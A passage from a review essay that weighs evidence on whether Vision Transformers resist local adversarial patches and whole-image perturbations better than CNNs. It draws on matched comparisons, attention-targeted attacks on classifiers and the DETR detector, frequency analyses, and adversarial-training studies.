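For small $\tau$, up to roughly $\lVert\mu\rVert_2/\log d_h$, where $d_h$ is the key dimension, training proceeds almost as it would on clean data, and the model learns to attend to the signal. No permitted perturbation can then change an attention weight by more than a factor of about 1.36. This bound rules out the kind of takeover in the worked example, but only because the attacker's budget is small for every patch.

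For moderate $\tau$, up to about the strength of the signal, the perturbations cancel what attention would have learned, so the attention weights stay close to uniform and the ViT behaves like a linear model. The dilution argument assumes equal weights, and here they appear because attention has learned nothing. The model can still become robust, but it needs a stronger signal relative to the noise and more training steps, by a factor equal to the number of patches.

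In both regimes, if there is enough data and signal, the model fits its training set almost perfectly and still has a low error on new perturbed examples. With $\mathrm{SNR}$ the signal-to-noise ratio, $D$ the dimension of a patch and $C$ a constant, the error is at most

$$\exp\left(-C\,D\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}\right)^2\right)$$

Once $\tau$ reaches the strength of the signal, the attacker can erase the signal, so every classifier, whatever its architecture, has an error of at least 25%.

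An adversarial patch does not fit this budget, because the attacker can change its few pixels by any amount. Zhang and colleagues remark that the guarantee can fail even when the attacker alters only one entry of the input, if the size of that change is unlimited. The theorem therefore covers small changes spread over all patches and does not protect against a large local change.

The proof also treats the number of patches as a constant, so it cannot show whether more patches mean more dilution. It requires a patch dimension far larger than the square of the number of training examples, and ImageNet, with 1.3 million pictures and 768 numbers per patch, is far from meeting that condition. Zhang and colleagues did find the predicted dependence on sample size and signal strength in experiments, including some with a standard ViT-Base on small image sets with added noise. But those experiments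 limited the overall size of the perturbations, so they don't test a strong local patch either.

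## Test-time attacks confined to a small region

### Damaged patches and adversarial patches

The most careful test of a strong local patch is a matched comparison that Gu and colleagues presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022. They paired DeiT-small (22 million parameters) with ResNet50 (25 million), and DeiT-tiny (5 million) with ResNet18 (12 million), and trained all four on ImageNet with the published DeiT recipe. On clean images, DeiT-small reached 79.9% accuracy and ResNet50 78.8%, while DeiT-tiny reached 72.2% and ResNet18 69.4%.

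Gu and colleagues also showed why the matching matters. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with and without two normalisation techniques that some popular CNNs use. Clean accuracy changed by less than half a point, but the fooling rate of a single adversarial patch rose from 35.9% to 71.1%. That increase is larger than the gap between the architectures in either matched pair under the one-patch attack.

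The main study tested both natural corruptions and adversarial patches. It first took 10,000 pictures that both models of a pair classified correctly and applied 15 kinds of natural corruption, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen patches among the 196 in each picture. It then optimised adversarial patches separately for each picture and model. These patches coincided with cells of the ViT's grid, and their pixels could take any value. The only objective of the optimisation was to lower the probability of the correct label, and it made no explicit use of attention.

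| Patches altered | DeiT-small fooled | ResNet50 fooled | DeiT-tiny fooled | ResNet18 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 1.8% | 3.7% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| 96 corrupted | 7.4% | 18.2% | 14.6% | 31.6% |
| 160 corrupted | 22.1% | 43.4% | 35.8% | 56.4% |
| All 196 corrupted | 38.9% | 49.8% | 55.9% | 61.3% |
| 1 adversarial | 61.5% | 30.6% | 63.3% | 39.4% |
| 2 adversarial | 95.4% | 59.3% | 95.8% | 73.8% |
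| 4 adversarial | 100% | 87.2% | 100% | 96.1% |

The results for natural corruption support the suppression claim. With 96 patches corrupted, about half the picture, ResNet50 made roughly two and a half times as many errors as DeiT-small. With every patch corrupted, it made only 1.3 times as many. We would expect this smaller gap if attention helps by shifting weight towards clean patches, since none are left. But damage to half the picture is hardly a local perturbation. When Gu and colleagues corrupted only about four patches, both architectures kept nearly all their accuracy, so small natural corruptions leave little room for an advantage from attention to appear.

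The results for adversarial patches contradict the claim that global self-attention suppresses local perturbations. One optimised patch covering half a percent of the image fooled DeiT-small twice as often as it fooled ResNet50. It also did far more harm to DeiT-small than 96 corrupted patches did, so the area altered is a poor guide to the damage. We would expect this from the attention formula when the attacker can search for pixels that draw attention.

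Variations on the attack gave the same ranking. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, a single patch succeeded on 24.9% of images for DeiT-small and 7.4% for ResNet50. Successful attacks also took fewer optimisation steps on the ViTs than on the convolutional networks (294 against 455 for the larger pair of models, and 65 against 342 for the smaller pair).

To find out which part of the ViT is responsible, Gu and colleagues trained further architectures. MLP-Mixer, like ResMLP, mixes all patches using fixed weights, and a single adversarial patch fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as it fooled ResNet50. Swin, which computes attention inside small windows, was also about as robust as the CNNs. LeViT, which combines convolutions with attention, fell between the CNNs and the ViTs. Neither global mixing with fixed weights nor local mixing with input-dependent weights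 made a model much more vulnerable than the CNNs. The ViTs, which mix globally with input-dependent weights, were the most vulnerable. The Mixer they tested is larger than DeiT-small, so this comparison is less closely matched than the main one. However, Gu and colleagues also made DeiT harder to fool by flattening its attention weights, which also suggests that input-dependent global weights contribute to the vulnerability.

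### Position and the patch grid

The averages don't show how strongly the fooling rate on ResNet18 depended on the position of the attacked region. Gu and colleagues measured rates from 17% in two of the corners to 60% near the centre, while the rates on DeiT-tiny were similar across the picture. ResNet18 was almost as easy to fool near the centre as DeiT-tiny was on average, so much of the gap between the two models comes from the outer positions.

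Objects in ImageNet pictures tend to be in the middle, which could explain this pattern. Gu and colleagues tested this by repeating the attack on ResNet with pictures whose main object was in a corner, and the centre was still the most vulnerable place. DeiT was equally vulnerable everywhere, even when all the objects were central. The researchers suggest that central pixels affect more units in a ResNet, whereas every patch in a ViT interacts equally with all the others. If so, a CNN partly suppresses a local pattern near the edge, and global attention removes that protection.

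Not all Transformers are equally robust at every position. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reports an attack on each of the 196 positions in Swin, whose accuracy varied sharply and irregularly with the position attacked.

Alignment with the grid also affects whether a patch still fools a DeiT model after being moved. Gu and colleagues moved finished patches without optimising them again. On DeiT-small, a patch shifted by one pixel succeeded about 0.3% of the time. A shift of 16 pixels, which put the patch exactly on a neighbouring cell, raised that to 8%, and to nearly 30% on DeiT-tiny. On the ResNets, the fooling rate stayed below 1% after every shift. Gu and colleagues call the realigned patches "highly effective", which seems too strong for 8% when the original rate was 61.5%, but they clearly did better than patches shifted by one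 pixel. Patches 112 pixels wide showed a similar pattern on DeiT-small, with a fooling rate of about 35% after a 16-pixel shift and about 5% after a 4-pixel shift.

An attacker can also optimise the patch from the start for a position that is not aligned with the grid. With patches at random positions, the fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still higher than on ResNet50. ResNet50 has no patch grid, so its rate should stay near 30.6%. On that assumption, alignment with the grid explains about 14 of the 31 percentage points between the two models, leaving 17 unexplained.

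*One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) reports that ViTs are more sensitive to changes at the centre of a grid cell than at its edges, and traces this to the embedding layer, which applies the same learned weights to every cell. An attacker with a printed sticker can't place it on the grid with pixel precision, so results for adversarial patches aligned with the grid probably overstate how much the grid helps such an attacker.

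### How many pixels change, and by how much

Fu and colleagues compared how well transformers and convolutional networks withstand different kinds of local change. They attacked the official pretrained DeiTs and ResNets on 2,500 ImageNet pictures. The models were comparable in size, but their training was not matched. The attack, Patch-Fool, alters the patch that receives the most attention in DeiT, or the patch with the largest gradients in ResNet. On DeiT, it also optimises the pixels to draw attention to the patch. They then limited either how many of the patch's 256 pixels could change or how much each could change on a scale from 0 to 255.

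| Change allowed within one patch | DeiT-S accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 pixels, any amount | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| About 50 pixels, any amount | 59.7% | 49.0% |
| About 150 pixels, any amount | 26.8% | 30.7% |
| About 250 pixels, any amount | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| All pixels, by at most 8 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| All pixels, by at most 32 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| All pixels, by at most 128 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
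| All pixels, any amount | 6.3% | 24.0% |

In both halves of the table, DeiT-S is more robust than ResNet-50 when few pixels change or the changes are faint, but less robust when the attacker can rewrite most of the patch. The point at which the ranking reverses depends on the models and the number of patches. In the larger pair, DeiT-B was still ahead of ResNet-152 with about 200 altered pixels, by 32.1% to 25.1%. With four patches instead of one, DeiT-S already fell behind ResNet-50 at a limit of 32.

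This roughly fits the attention formula, since only a strong change can move the patch's key far enough to capture a large share of the attention. But the matched comparison, in which the models were trained equally, casts doubt on DeiT's advantage against faint changes. Gu and colleagues also tried faint patches, with a limit of 8 per pixel, and a single one fooled DeiT-small 4.1% of the time and ResNet50 2.9%. For patches 32 pixels wide, the rates were 38.7% and 20.9%. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, an attack with the same limit made ResNet-50 misclassify about a third of the pictures it normally gets right, and DeiT-S about a sixth. Training probably explains part of this disagreement, but it may not explain all of it, because the two attacks choose positions differently. The crossover was found in a particular set of downloadable models and is weak evidence that attention suppresses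 faint patterns.

Fu and colleagues also kept the number of altered pixels at about 250 and varied how widely they could be spread. When all of them were in one patch, ResNet-50 kept 24.0% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 7.9%. When they could be anywhere in the image, the accuracies were 0.2% and 3.6%. Confining the pattern to a small area therefore protected the CNN much more than the ViT, the opposite of what the suppression claim predicts.

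The results differ when an attack changes very few pixels. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) compares models that link images with text. ALIGN, whose image encoder is a CNN, was the most vulnerable. A contiguous block of 16 pixels fooled it 99% of the time when any wrong answer counted as a success. Most of the models with a ViT encoder were more vulnerable to scattered pixels than to a contiguous block, and scattered pixels can alter more tokens. These results agree with the top rows of the table, but ALIGN differs from the other models in much more than its encoder.

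Adversarial training against whole-image perturbations narrowed the gap between the smallest models. Under a one-patch attack, it raised DeiT-Ti's accuracy from 4.0% to 22.5% and ResNet-18's from 12.7% to 23.5%. With two patches, ResNet-18 was clearly ahead, with 11.6% accuracy to DeiT-Ti's 6.3%.

### Attacks aimed at the attention weights

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Give Me Your Attention* that ordinary attacks work mainly by changing the altered patch's value vector and barely affect how much attention the patch receives. These attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. In the ViTs and DeiTs examined, the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part through the values. When an attention weight is close to zero or one, the softmax barely responds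 to small changes in score, so an attack can fail to find a large change in attention because the first steps towards it bring almost no gain.

The attention term in Patch-Fool has the same weakness, because Fu and colleagues compute it after the softmax. Lovisotto and colleagues compute theirs from the scores before the softmax.

They also examined when one token can receive nearly all the attention. In a simplified layer with random tokens, they measured how far one token had to move before it received 99% of the attention from at least 95% of the queries. The token had to move less when the query and key maps had larger weights, when the vectors had more dimensions, and when the average token was further from zero. An average far from zero separates the queries and keys into two distant clusters, so moving one key towards the queries raises its score with almost all of them.

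Trained models seem to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, the combined query and key maps can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training. In DeiT-B the factor is 175. The takeover in the theory section's worked example therefore looks realistic, at least for the early layers.

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked publicly available classifiers by placing a 16 by 16 patch in the top left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the models' accuracy under attack. "Momentum" is a standard improvement to the optimiser and does not involve attention.

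| Attack | ResNet50 | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-B with 384-pixel input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 85.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Random search, no gradients | 70.8% | 49.8% | 57.3% | 71.2% |
| Plain gradient attack | 55.1% | 13.5% | 36.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient attack with momentum | 49.0% | 3.1% | 16.8% | 41.7% |
| The same, also aimed at attention | not applicable | 0.1% | 13.1% | 40.6% |

Targeting attention strengthened the attack on all three Transformers, but the plain attack with momentum already caused most of the loss in accuracy. The attention term mattered more on the 384-pixel version of ViT-B, where it reduced accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9%. These larger inputs contain 576 patches, so the attacker controls a smaller share of the tokens. DeiT-B resisted the attack much better at that size, as expected from the dilution argument, but ViT-B still misclassified nearly every image.

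The top left corner is a favourable test position for a CNN. With the patch in the centre, ResNet50 fell to about 31% under the attack with momentum, while the Transformers changed little. ResNet50 still did better than ViT-B and DeiT-B at the normal input size, but worse than DeiT-B at 384 pixels. The ranking of these unmatched models therefore depends partly on the position of the patch.

The effect was strongest in DETR, an object detector in which a CNN extracts a grid of features and a Transformer relates all the grid positions to each other. Lovisotto and colleagues put a patch covering less than 0.64% of the picture near the top left corner and tried to stop the detector from finding objects elsewhere. They measured detection quality by mean average precision, which has a maximum of 100, and excluded objects mostly covered by the patch. On 100 pictures, the version with a ResNet101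 backbone scored 54.4 without a patch, 31.8 under a plain attack and 2.1 when the attack also targeted attention. Optimising the patch for attention alone, without using the detector's output, also reduced the score to 2.1. The version with a ResNet50 backbone still scored 21.0 under the combined attack.

The attention term targeted one token out of at least 625 in these two versions. With equal weights, that token would supply at most 0.16% of each sum. Here global attention spread a local pattern across the whole scene instead of suppressing it. Lovisotto and colleagues did not attack a purely convolutional detector in the same way, so the experiment establishes the mechanism but does not rank the two architectures. The mechanism also depends on global attention. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Corrupting Attention* that many newer detectors let each query read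 only a few sampled positions, so one captured token can no longer attract every query.

### Whether these attacks are unfair to Transformers

A defender of the suppression claim could object that Patch-Fool and the attack of Lovisotto and colleagues exploit attention, which CNNs do not have. If researchers compare an attack designed around attention with a generic attack on a ResNet, the Transformer may appear less robust because more work went into breaking it.

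The gap also appears under attacks that were not designed for transformers, which weakens the objection. Gu and colleagues used a patch attack from 2018, two years before ViTs appeared, and fooled DeiT-S twice as often as ResNet-50. Fu and colleagues also ran their attack with the ordinary classification loss and a randomly chosen patch, which left DeiT-S with 7.4% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 31.6%. The random search in the table above, which uses neither gradients nor knowledge of the architecture, also hurt ViT-B and DeiT-B more than ResNet-50.

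The objection has some merit for larger models. With the ordinary loss and the most damaging choice of patch for each model, Fu and colleagues measured nearly equal accuracy for DeiT-B (22.1%) and ResNet-152 (22.6%). Adding the attention term lowered DeiT-B to 19.0%, so a claim that DeiT-B is clearly weaker against one patch would depend on that specialised term. The same claim for two patches would not depend on it, because the ordinary loss already reduced DeiT-B to 1.3% and ResNet-152 to 7.4%.

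The choice of attack can also bias a comparison against CNNs. In *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024), the attacker sees only the model's final label and can alter more than one patch. ResNet50 looked weaker than the ViTs under attacks designed for CNNs, but under a different attack it was harder to fool than three sizes of DeiT and the smallest Swin.

Fairness also depends on the purpose of the test. To rank architectures, researchers should put equal effort into attacking each one. If they rely on attention to suppress a malicious pattern, they should test it with an adaptive attack, because they have to assume that the attacker knows about attention.

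### Newer models

The 2025 and 2026 comparisons described here tested patches on more recent models but did not match the models' training. The one most favourable to Transformers, *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026), applied ten ready-made adversarial patches to 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 82.7% for ViT-B/16, from 85.7% to 83.7% for Swin-Tiny, and from 82.7% to 60.9% for ResNet-50. With impulse noise added (isolated pixels set to extreme values), ViT-B/16 still had 62.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 12.5%. Kumar and Agarwal attribute the Transformers' greater robustness to global attention.

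Their patches came from an earlier collection and had been optimised against three CNNs: AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. For a ViT, such a patch is closer to natural damage than to an attack, because nobody optimised its pixels to draw the ViT's attention. Patches often fail to transfer between models anyway. When Gu and colleagues moved their 16-pixel patches from one model to another, at most 2.2% worked. Swin-Tiny also did as well as ViT-B/16 even though it computes attention only inside small windows, so global attention is an unlikely explanation for the result. The experiment does show that transformers have a practical benefit against an attacker who has prepared a patch for CNNs and can't adapt it.

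A similar caution applies to a 2021 comparison by Bai and colleagues. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), they found that DeiT-S and ResNet-50 were equally robust to adversarial patches made from textures when trained the same way. Gu and colleagues, however, found a gap in robustness. The results may differ because an attacker limited to textures has less freedom than one who can choose every pixel.

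Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, used patches to attack four ViT-B/16 models that they had fine-tuned to recognise whether a picture contains a person. The attacked models missed between 40.0% and 99.97% of the people, depending on how each had been pretrained. A model built on DINOv3, a recent method that learns from unlabelled pictures, missed 65.2%. The patches were large, covering 30% to 60% of the picture, and none of the targets was a CNN. But the spread of 60 percentage points within one architecture is much larger than the gap between DeiT-small and ResNet50, so any comparison of differently trained models is hard to interpret.

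*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents an attack on object detectors that uses only the detector's scores. It made detections disappear in 77.5% of cases on YOLOv5 and 89.7% on Faster R-CNN, both CNNs, and in 59.1% on YOLOS, a Transformer. The Transformer was more robust here, but the CNN was more robust to the random search of Lovisotto and colleagues, which also worked without gradients. The three detectors differ in design, size and training, so the lower figure for YOLOS can't be attributed to attention. An attack that succeeds more than half the time is also weak support for the idea that attention suppresses local perturbations.

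## Test-time attacks spread over the whole image, and the effect of training

### The early comparisons

The Transformers' reputation for robustness comes mainly from whole-image perturbations. Its best-known source is the comparison by Shao and colleagues, who posted it in 2021 and published a longer version in 2022. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a range of public models, using two standard methods. Projected gradient descent (PGD) builds a perturbation in many small steps:

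$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x_0,\epsilon}\bigl(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t, y))\bigr)$$

Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the clip operation keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of the original. AutoAttack runs four attacks, including two improved versions of PGD and a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail.

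The table gives some of the accuracies under AutoAttack. The limits are in brightness levels, and an ordinary image file has 256 levels per colour.

| Model | How it combines information | No attack | Limit of 0.26 levels | Limit of 0.77 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | Global attention | 76.7% | 59.8% | 26.0% |
| ViT-S/16 | Global attention | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% |
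| ViT-B/16 | Global attention | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% |
| DeiT-S | Global attention | 77.7% | 30.2% | 1.2% |
| DeiT-B | Global attention | 81.3% | 20.4% | 0.3% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Fixed-weight mixing | 73.8% | 34.5% | 3.8% |
| Swin-S | Attention in windows | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolution | 82.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | Convolution | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% |

ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d are equally accurate on clean images, but under the weaker attack the ViT's accuracy fell to 48.1% and the ResNet's to 13.2%. Shao and colleagues also checked that PGD had not got stuck on the ViT. With more steps, the ViT's loss levelled off at a much lower value than ResNet18's.

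The attacks are extremely faint, however. Saving the picture in an ordinary file would erase a change of 0.26 levels, because pixel values are rounded to whole levels. At a limit of 2.6 levels, every model in the table fell to 0.1% or less, so the ViTs' advantage exists only in a narrow range of perturbation sizes.

Training also strongly affects these accuracies. DeiT-B and the two ViT-B/16 models share the same 87-million-parameter design, yet their accuracies range from 20.4% to 59.8%. The best of the three was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of Transformer failures, attributes the 59.8% to adversarial training, but this model was not trained that way.

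Whether a model uses attention doesn't predict its ranking very well either. MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, did better than DeiT-S, and Swin-S did worse than ResNet50-32x4d. Global reach might help here, since Mixer has it and Swin mostly lacks it. Under the one-patch attack of Gu and colleagues, Mixer and Swin were about as robust as CNNs, and the ViTs were the most vulnerable.

In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) found a similar advantage for ViTs. With a limit of 0.3 levels, PGD made ResNet-50 misclassify 86.3% of the pictures and ViT-B/16 63.6%. At a limit of one level, the figures were 99.5% and 97.5%. These models were also public, and Benz and colleagues warn that it is nearly impossible to rule out causes other than architecture in such a comparison.

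### The explanation by frequency

Shao and colleagues tested their frequency explanation by computing PGD perturbations, removing part of their frequency content and adding the rest to the picture. At a limit of 2.6 levels, the high-frequency part alone reduced ResNet50-32x4d to 3.3% accuracy and ViT-B/16 to 33.4%. With only the low-frequency part, the ResNet kept 59.0% and the ViT 55.8%. In this pair, the ViT's advantage lay entirely in the high frequencies. (The two parts are very unequal. The high-frequency filter kept about 73% of the frequency components and the low-frequency filter 2%, so we can compare models under the same filter but not the two filters with each other.)

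It is less clear that attention filters out high-frequency perturbations. Shao and colleagues also tested a hybrid that has as many global attention layers as ViT-B/16 but gets its tokens from a ResNet instead of directly from the pixels. The high-frequency part of the perturbation reduced the hybrid's accuracy to 7.3%. If the attention layers removed such perturbations by themselves, they should have protected the hybrid too. Cutting the image into patches isn't sufficient either, because MLP-Mixer also does that and its accuracy fell to 6.7%. However, the comparison with MLP-Mixer is complicated by training data, since the ViT had seen a much larger dataset.

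More plausibly, models differ in which features they learn to use. Benz and colleagues filtered high or low frequencies out of clean images. The CNNs lost accuracy faster without the high frequencies, and the ViTs lost it fastest without the low frequencies. The Mixers behaved more like the CNNs.

Relying on low frequencies can make a model less robust. Mondal and Jagtap describe an attack that changes the phase of an image's frequency components, which determines where the light and dark parts of each wave fall. The attack reduced the accuracy of ViT, DeiT and Swin faster than that of ResNets, even when the change was hard to see. ViTs' resistance to ordinary whole-image perturbations therefore does not extend to every faint change that covers the image.

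Benz and colleagues also suggest an explanation unrelated to frequency. They trained small networks to distinguish a picture of a vertical black stripe from one of a horizontal stripe. The perturbation that fooled the CNN repeated the wrong stripe all over the picture, while the one that fooled a fully connected network mainly contained a single stripe in the centre. A CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so it recognises a stripe at any position, and an attacker can add many faint copies. The perturbation that fooled the CNN was less than half as large as the one that fooled the ViT (12.55 against 27.82 in Euclidean length). Benz and colleagues call the link vague, and the task had only two pictures. If they are right, though, some of the CNNs' weakness depends on the attacker being able to change the whole picture, which an attacker limited to a small patch cannot do.

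### Why a local pattern is a different test

Dilution cannot explain an advantage against whole-image perturbations. Equal attention weights dilute a change in one patch, but if all 196 value vectors change by the same vector $u$, the output also changes by $u$. Changes in random directions would mostly cancel, leaving about 1/14 of their typical length, but an attacker can avoid this cancellation by optimising the perturbation. Attention also has no clean patches to shift its weight to. So when a ViT does better than a CNN under AutoAttack, the cause is probably something other than dilution.

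The perturbations also differ greatly in size. A whole-image perturbation limited to 0.26 levels has a Euclidean length of at most 0.39 when pixel values are scaled between 0 and 1. Rewriting a single 16 by 16 patch can produce a change of length 27.7. A model may handle the whole-image perturbation well and the patch change badly, as the ViTs in the one-patch experiments did.

One result from Shao and colleagues covers local changes, but only faint ones. They added random noise to each picture, removed it with a trained denoiser and took the most common prediction over many noisy copies. This procedure, called randomised smoothing, guarantees with high probability that no change below a certain Euclidean length can alter the label. For a length of 0.5, they certified 44.8% of pictures for DeiT-S, 39.7% for ViT-S/16 and 26.8% for ResNet50. The guarantee holds even if the whole change is inside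 one patch. But a change of that length, spread evenly over the 768 numbers in a patch, shifts each by only 4.6 brightness levels, far less than a sticker or a white square would. The denoiser also worked less well with the ResNet, so the gap partly reflects how accurately each network classifies denoised pictures.

### What remained after matching the training

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared small CNNs with much larger Transformers and trained the two kinds of model differently. They trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which are similar in size, for 100 passes over ImageNet, and the models reached clean accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9%.

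Under AutoAttack with a limit of 0.26 levels, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. This gap was about 4 percentage points, compared with 35 between the public ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d models. With a limit of four levels, a common standard in this literature, both DeiT-S and ResNet-50 fell to zero. The comparison was still not fully matched, because each model used the optimiser and augmentation customary for its architecture.

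The texture-patch test is the only part of the study that tests a local pattern directly, and in it DeiT-S lost its advantage over ResNet-50 once both had trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another. The attacker placed up to four patches from a dictionary of textures, covering at most 10% of the picture. DeiT-S, trained with CutMix, kept 47.7% accuracy, while ResNet-50, trained without it, kept only 19.7%. Adding CutMix raised ResNet-50 to 49.1%, and adding RandAugment (random changes of colour and geometry) as well raised it to 52.4%. With ten patches, this ResNet-50 was still ahead of DeiT-S, by 34.5% to 28.9%. Often seeing foreign rectangles in training pictures gives a model practice at ignoring them, whatever its architecture.

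The Transformer kept its advantage on shifted data, meaning test pictures that differ from the training pictures without anyone attacking the model. Bai and colleagues tried several training recipes for ResNet-50 and compared the best one with DeiT-S:

| Test | DeiT-S | ResNet-50, best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (difficult natural photographs), accuracy | 12.2% | 6.3% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures), accuracy | 13.0% | 10.8% |
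| ImageNet-C (noise, blur, weather and similar damage), error score, lower is better | 48.0 | 52.3 |

Bai and colleagues also trained each architecture to imitate the other. A ResNet-50 that learned from DeiT-S reached 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S that learned from ResNet-50 reached 10.9%. They conclude that DeiT-S's advantage comes from its self-attention-like architecture. This fits the result with naturally corrupted patches, where DeiT-S also made fewer errors than its matched ResNet.

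*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) weakens that conclusion. It redesigned ResNets without adding attention, and one version scored slightly better than DeiT-S on ImageNet-C (41.7 against 42.8, where lower is better). On ImageNet-A, the redesigned networks still had lower accuracy than DeiT-S at the usual input size of 224 pixels (11.8–14.0% against 19.9%), but larger inputs narrowed the gap (19.0–22.3% against 23.6%). The paper suggests that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller, so resolution may account for some of the apparent effect of attention.

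### Adversarial training

None of the models so far in this section had any defence against attacks. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked pictures, looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the loss under the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

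Bai and colleagues did this with a limit of four levels. At first, DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under a short PGD attack, because strong augmentation and attacks together made the images too hard to learn. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes through the training data raised this to about 44%. Under AutoAttack, ResNet-50 initially had 26.4% accuracy, compared with 35.5% for DeiT-S. ResNets normally use the activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner there. Replacing it with GELU, the smooth function that DeiT uses, raised ResNet-50 to 35.5% as well, so the apparent advantage of self-attention had come from the activation function.

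ResNet-50's training collapsed with DeiT's optimiser, and DeiT-S lost about 8 points of robust accuracy with the CNN recipe. Training both models with the same recipe would therefore have produced a large gap, favouring the model whose recipe was used.

Recent comparisons disagree about which family benefits more. In *EasyRobust*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models adversarially on ImageNet and attacked them with AutoAttack at four levels, on 5,000 pictures selected by RobustBench, a public robustness benchmark. ViT-S/16 kept 39.2% accuracy and ResNet50 kept 34.9%. The five best models in their list were all Transformers, led by Swin-B with 47.4%, although Swin was among the weakest models in the undefended comparison. ViT-B/16, which is about the same size as Swin-B and attends globally, kept 43.0%. Since Swin's attention is mostly local, global weighting is a poor explanation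 for the Transformers' lead.

The training recipes differed considerably. The basic settings in EasyRobust give CNNs 90 passes over the data with simple cropping and flipping, and ViTs 300 passes with much stronger augmentation. Mao and colleagues reduced this augmentation somewhat for adversarial training. They also say that ReLU is a handicap in adversarial training. When Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU, they gained 9 points, about twice the gap between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50 in EasyRobust.

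*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reaches the opposite ranking. It adversarially fine-tunes 40 pretrained models, with 5 to 90 million parameters each, on six small datasets, including aircraft, flowers and satellite pictures. It varies the loss and how much of the model is updated, and tunes the settings separately for each configuration. Its main measure, the Borda score, adds up each configuration's ranks on clean pictures, under three kinds of AutoAttack and under common corruptions. With 50 passes of full fine-tuning, a convolutional model was best on all six datasets. The overall winner was ConvNeXt-base, a CNN pretrained on a large labelled version of ImageNet, with an average accuracy of about 66% across all datasets and tests. A hybrid of convolution and attention had the second-best Borda score, but a differently pretrained ConvNeXt-base had a higher total accuracy.

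Architecture, pretraining and loss interacted in this study. The better of the two losses, TRADES, trains on clean pictures and adds a penalty when the attack changes the model's predictions. It helped CNNs and hybrids but made no difference on average for attention-based models. With only five passes, or with updates to the last layer alone, models pretrained with adversarial training performed best. The result for large CNNs also depends on a single design, ConvNeXt-base, the only one of that size. ConvNeXt borrows GELU, large filters and patch-like input from Transformers, so its success suggests that several of their useful features don't require attention.

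The least favourable result for ViTs comes from *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on CIFAR-10 and tested them with a version of AutoAttack that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 0.5. With two existing training methods, DenseNet-121, a CNN, kept 61.0% and 62.7% accuracy, compared with 52.4% and 48.5% for ViT-B/16. However, under a second attack, which used ten steps, the two architectures were within 2 points of each other.

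Wei and colleagues give two reasons for the ViT's losses. The first is that a CNN has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, while a ViT has to learn this from data, and CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images. They also argue that global attention makes gradients noisier, which makes the attacks used in training less accurate. The size of the input gradient varied more between batches for ViT-B/16 (relative variation 0.345) than for DenseNet-121 (0.268) or ResNet-18 (0.247). This fits their account but doesn't show whether attention or the lack of data caused the greater variation, since the ViT had both.

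Patch size may be a simpler problem. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, so a standard ViT-B/16 would cut each one into four patches unless Wei and colleagues enlarged them. Shao and colleagues avoided this by shrinking the patches to 4 by 4 pixels and starting from a model pretrained on ImageNet. Without adversarial training, that ViT kept 62.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with a limit of 0.77 levels, slightly more than the 59.2% of a wide ResNet.

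| Comparison | Data for adversarial training | Pretraining | Higher robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | ImageNet | None | Equal, with GELU in both |
| Mao and colleagues | ImageNet | None reported | Transformers |
| *A Guide to Robust Generalization* | Six small datasets | Varied, often on very large datasets | CNNs, mainly ConvNeXt |
| Wei and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | None | CNNs |

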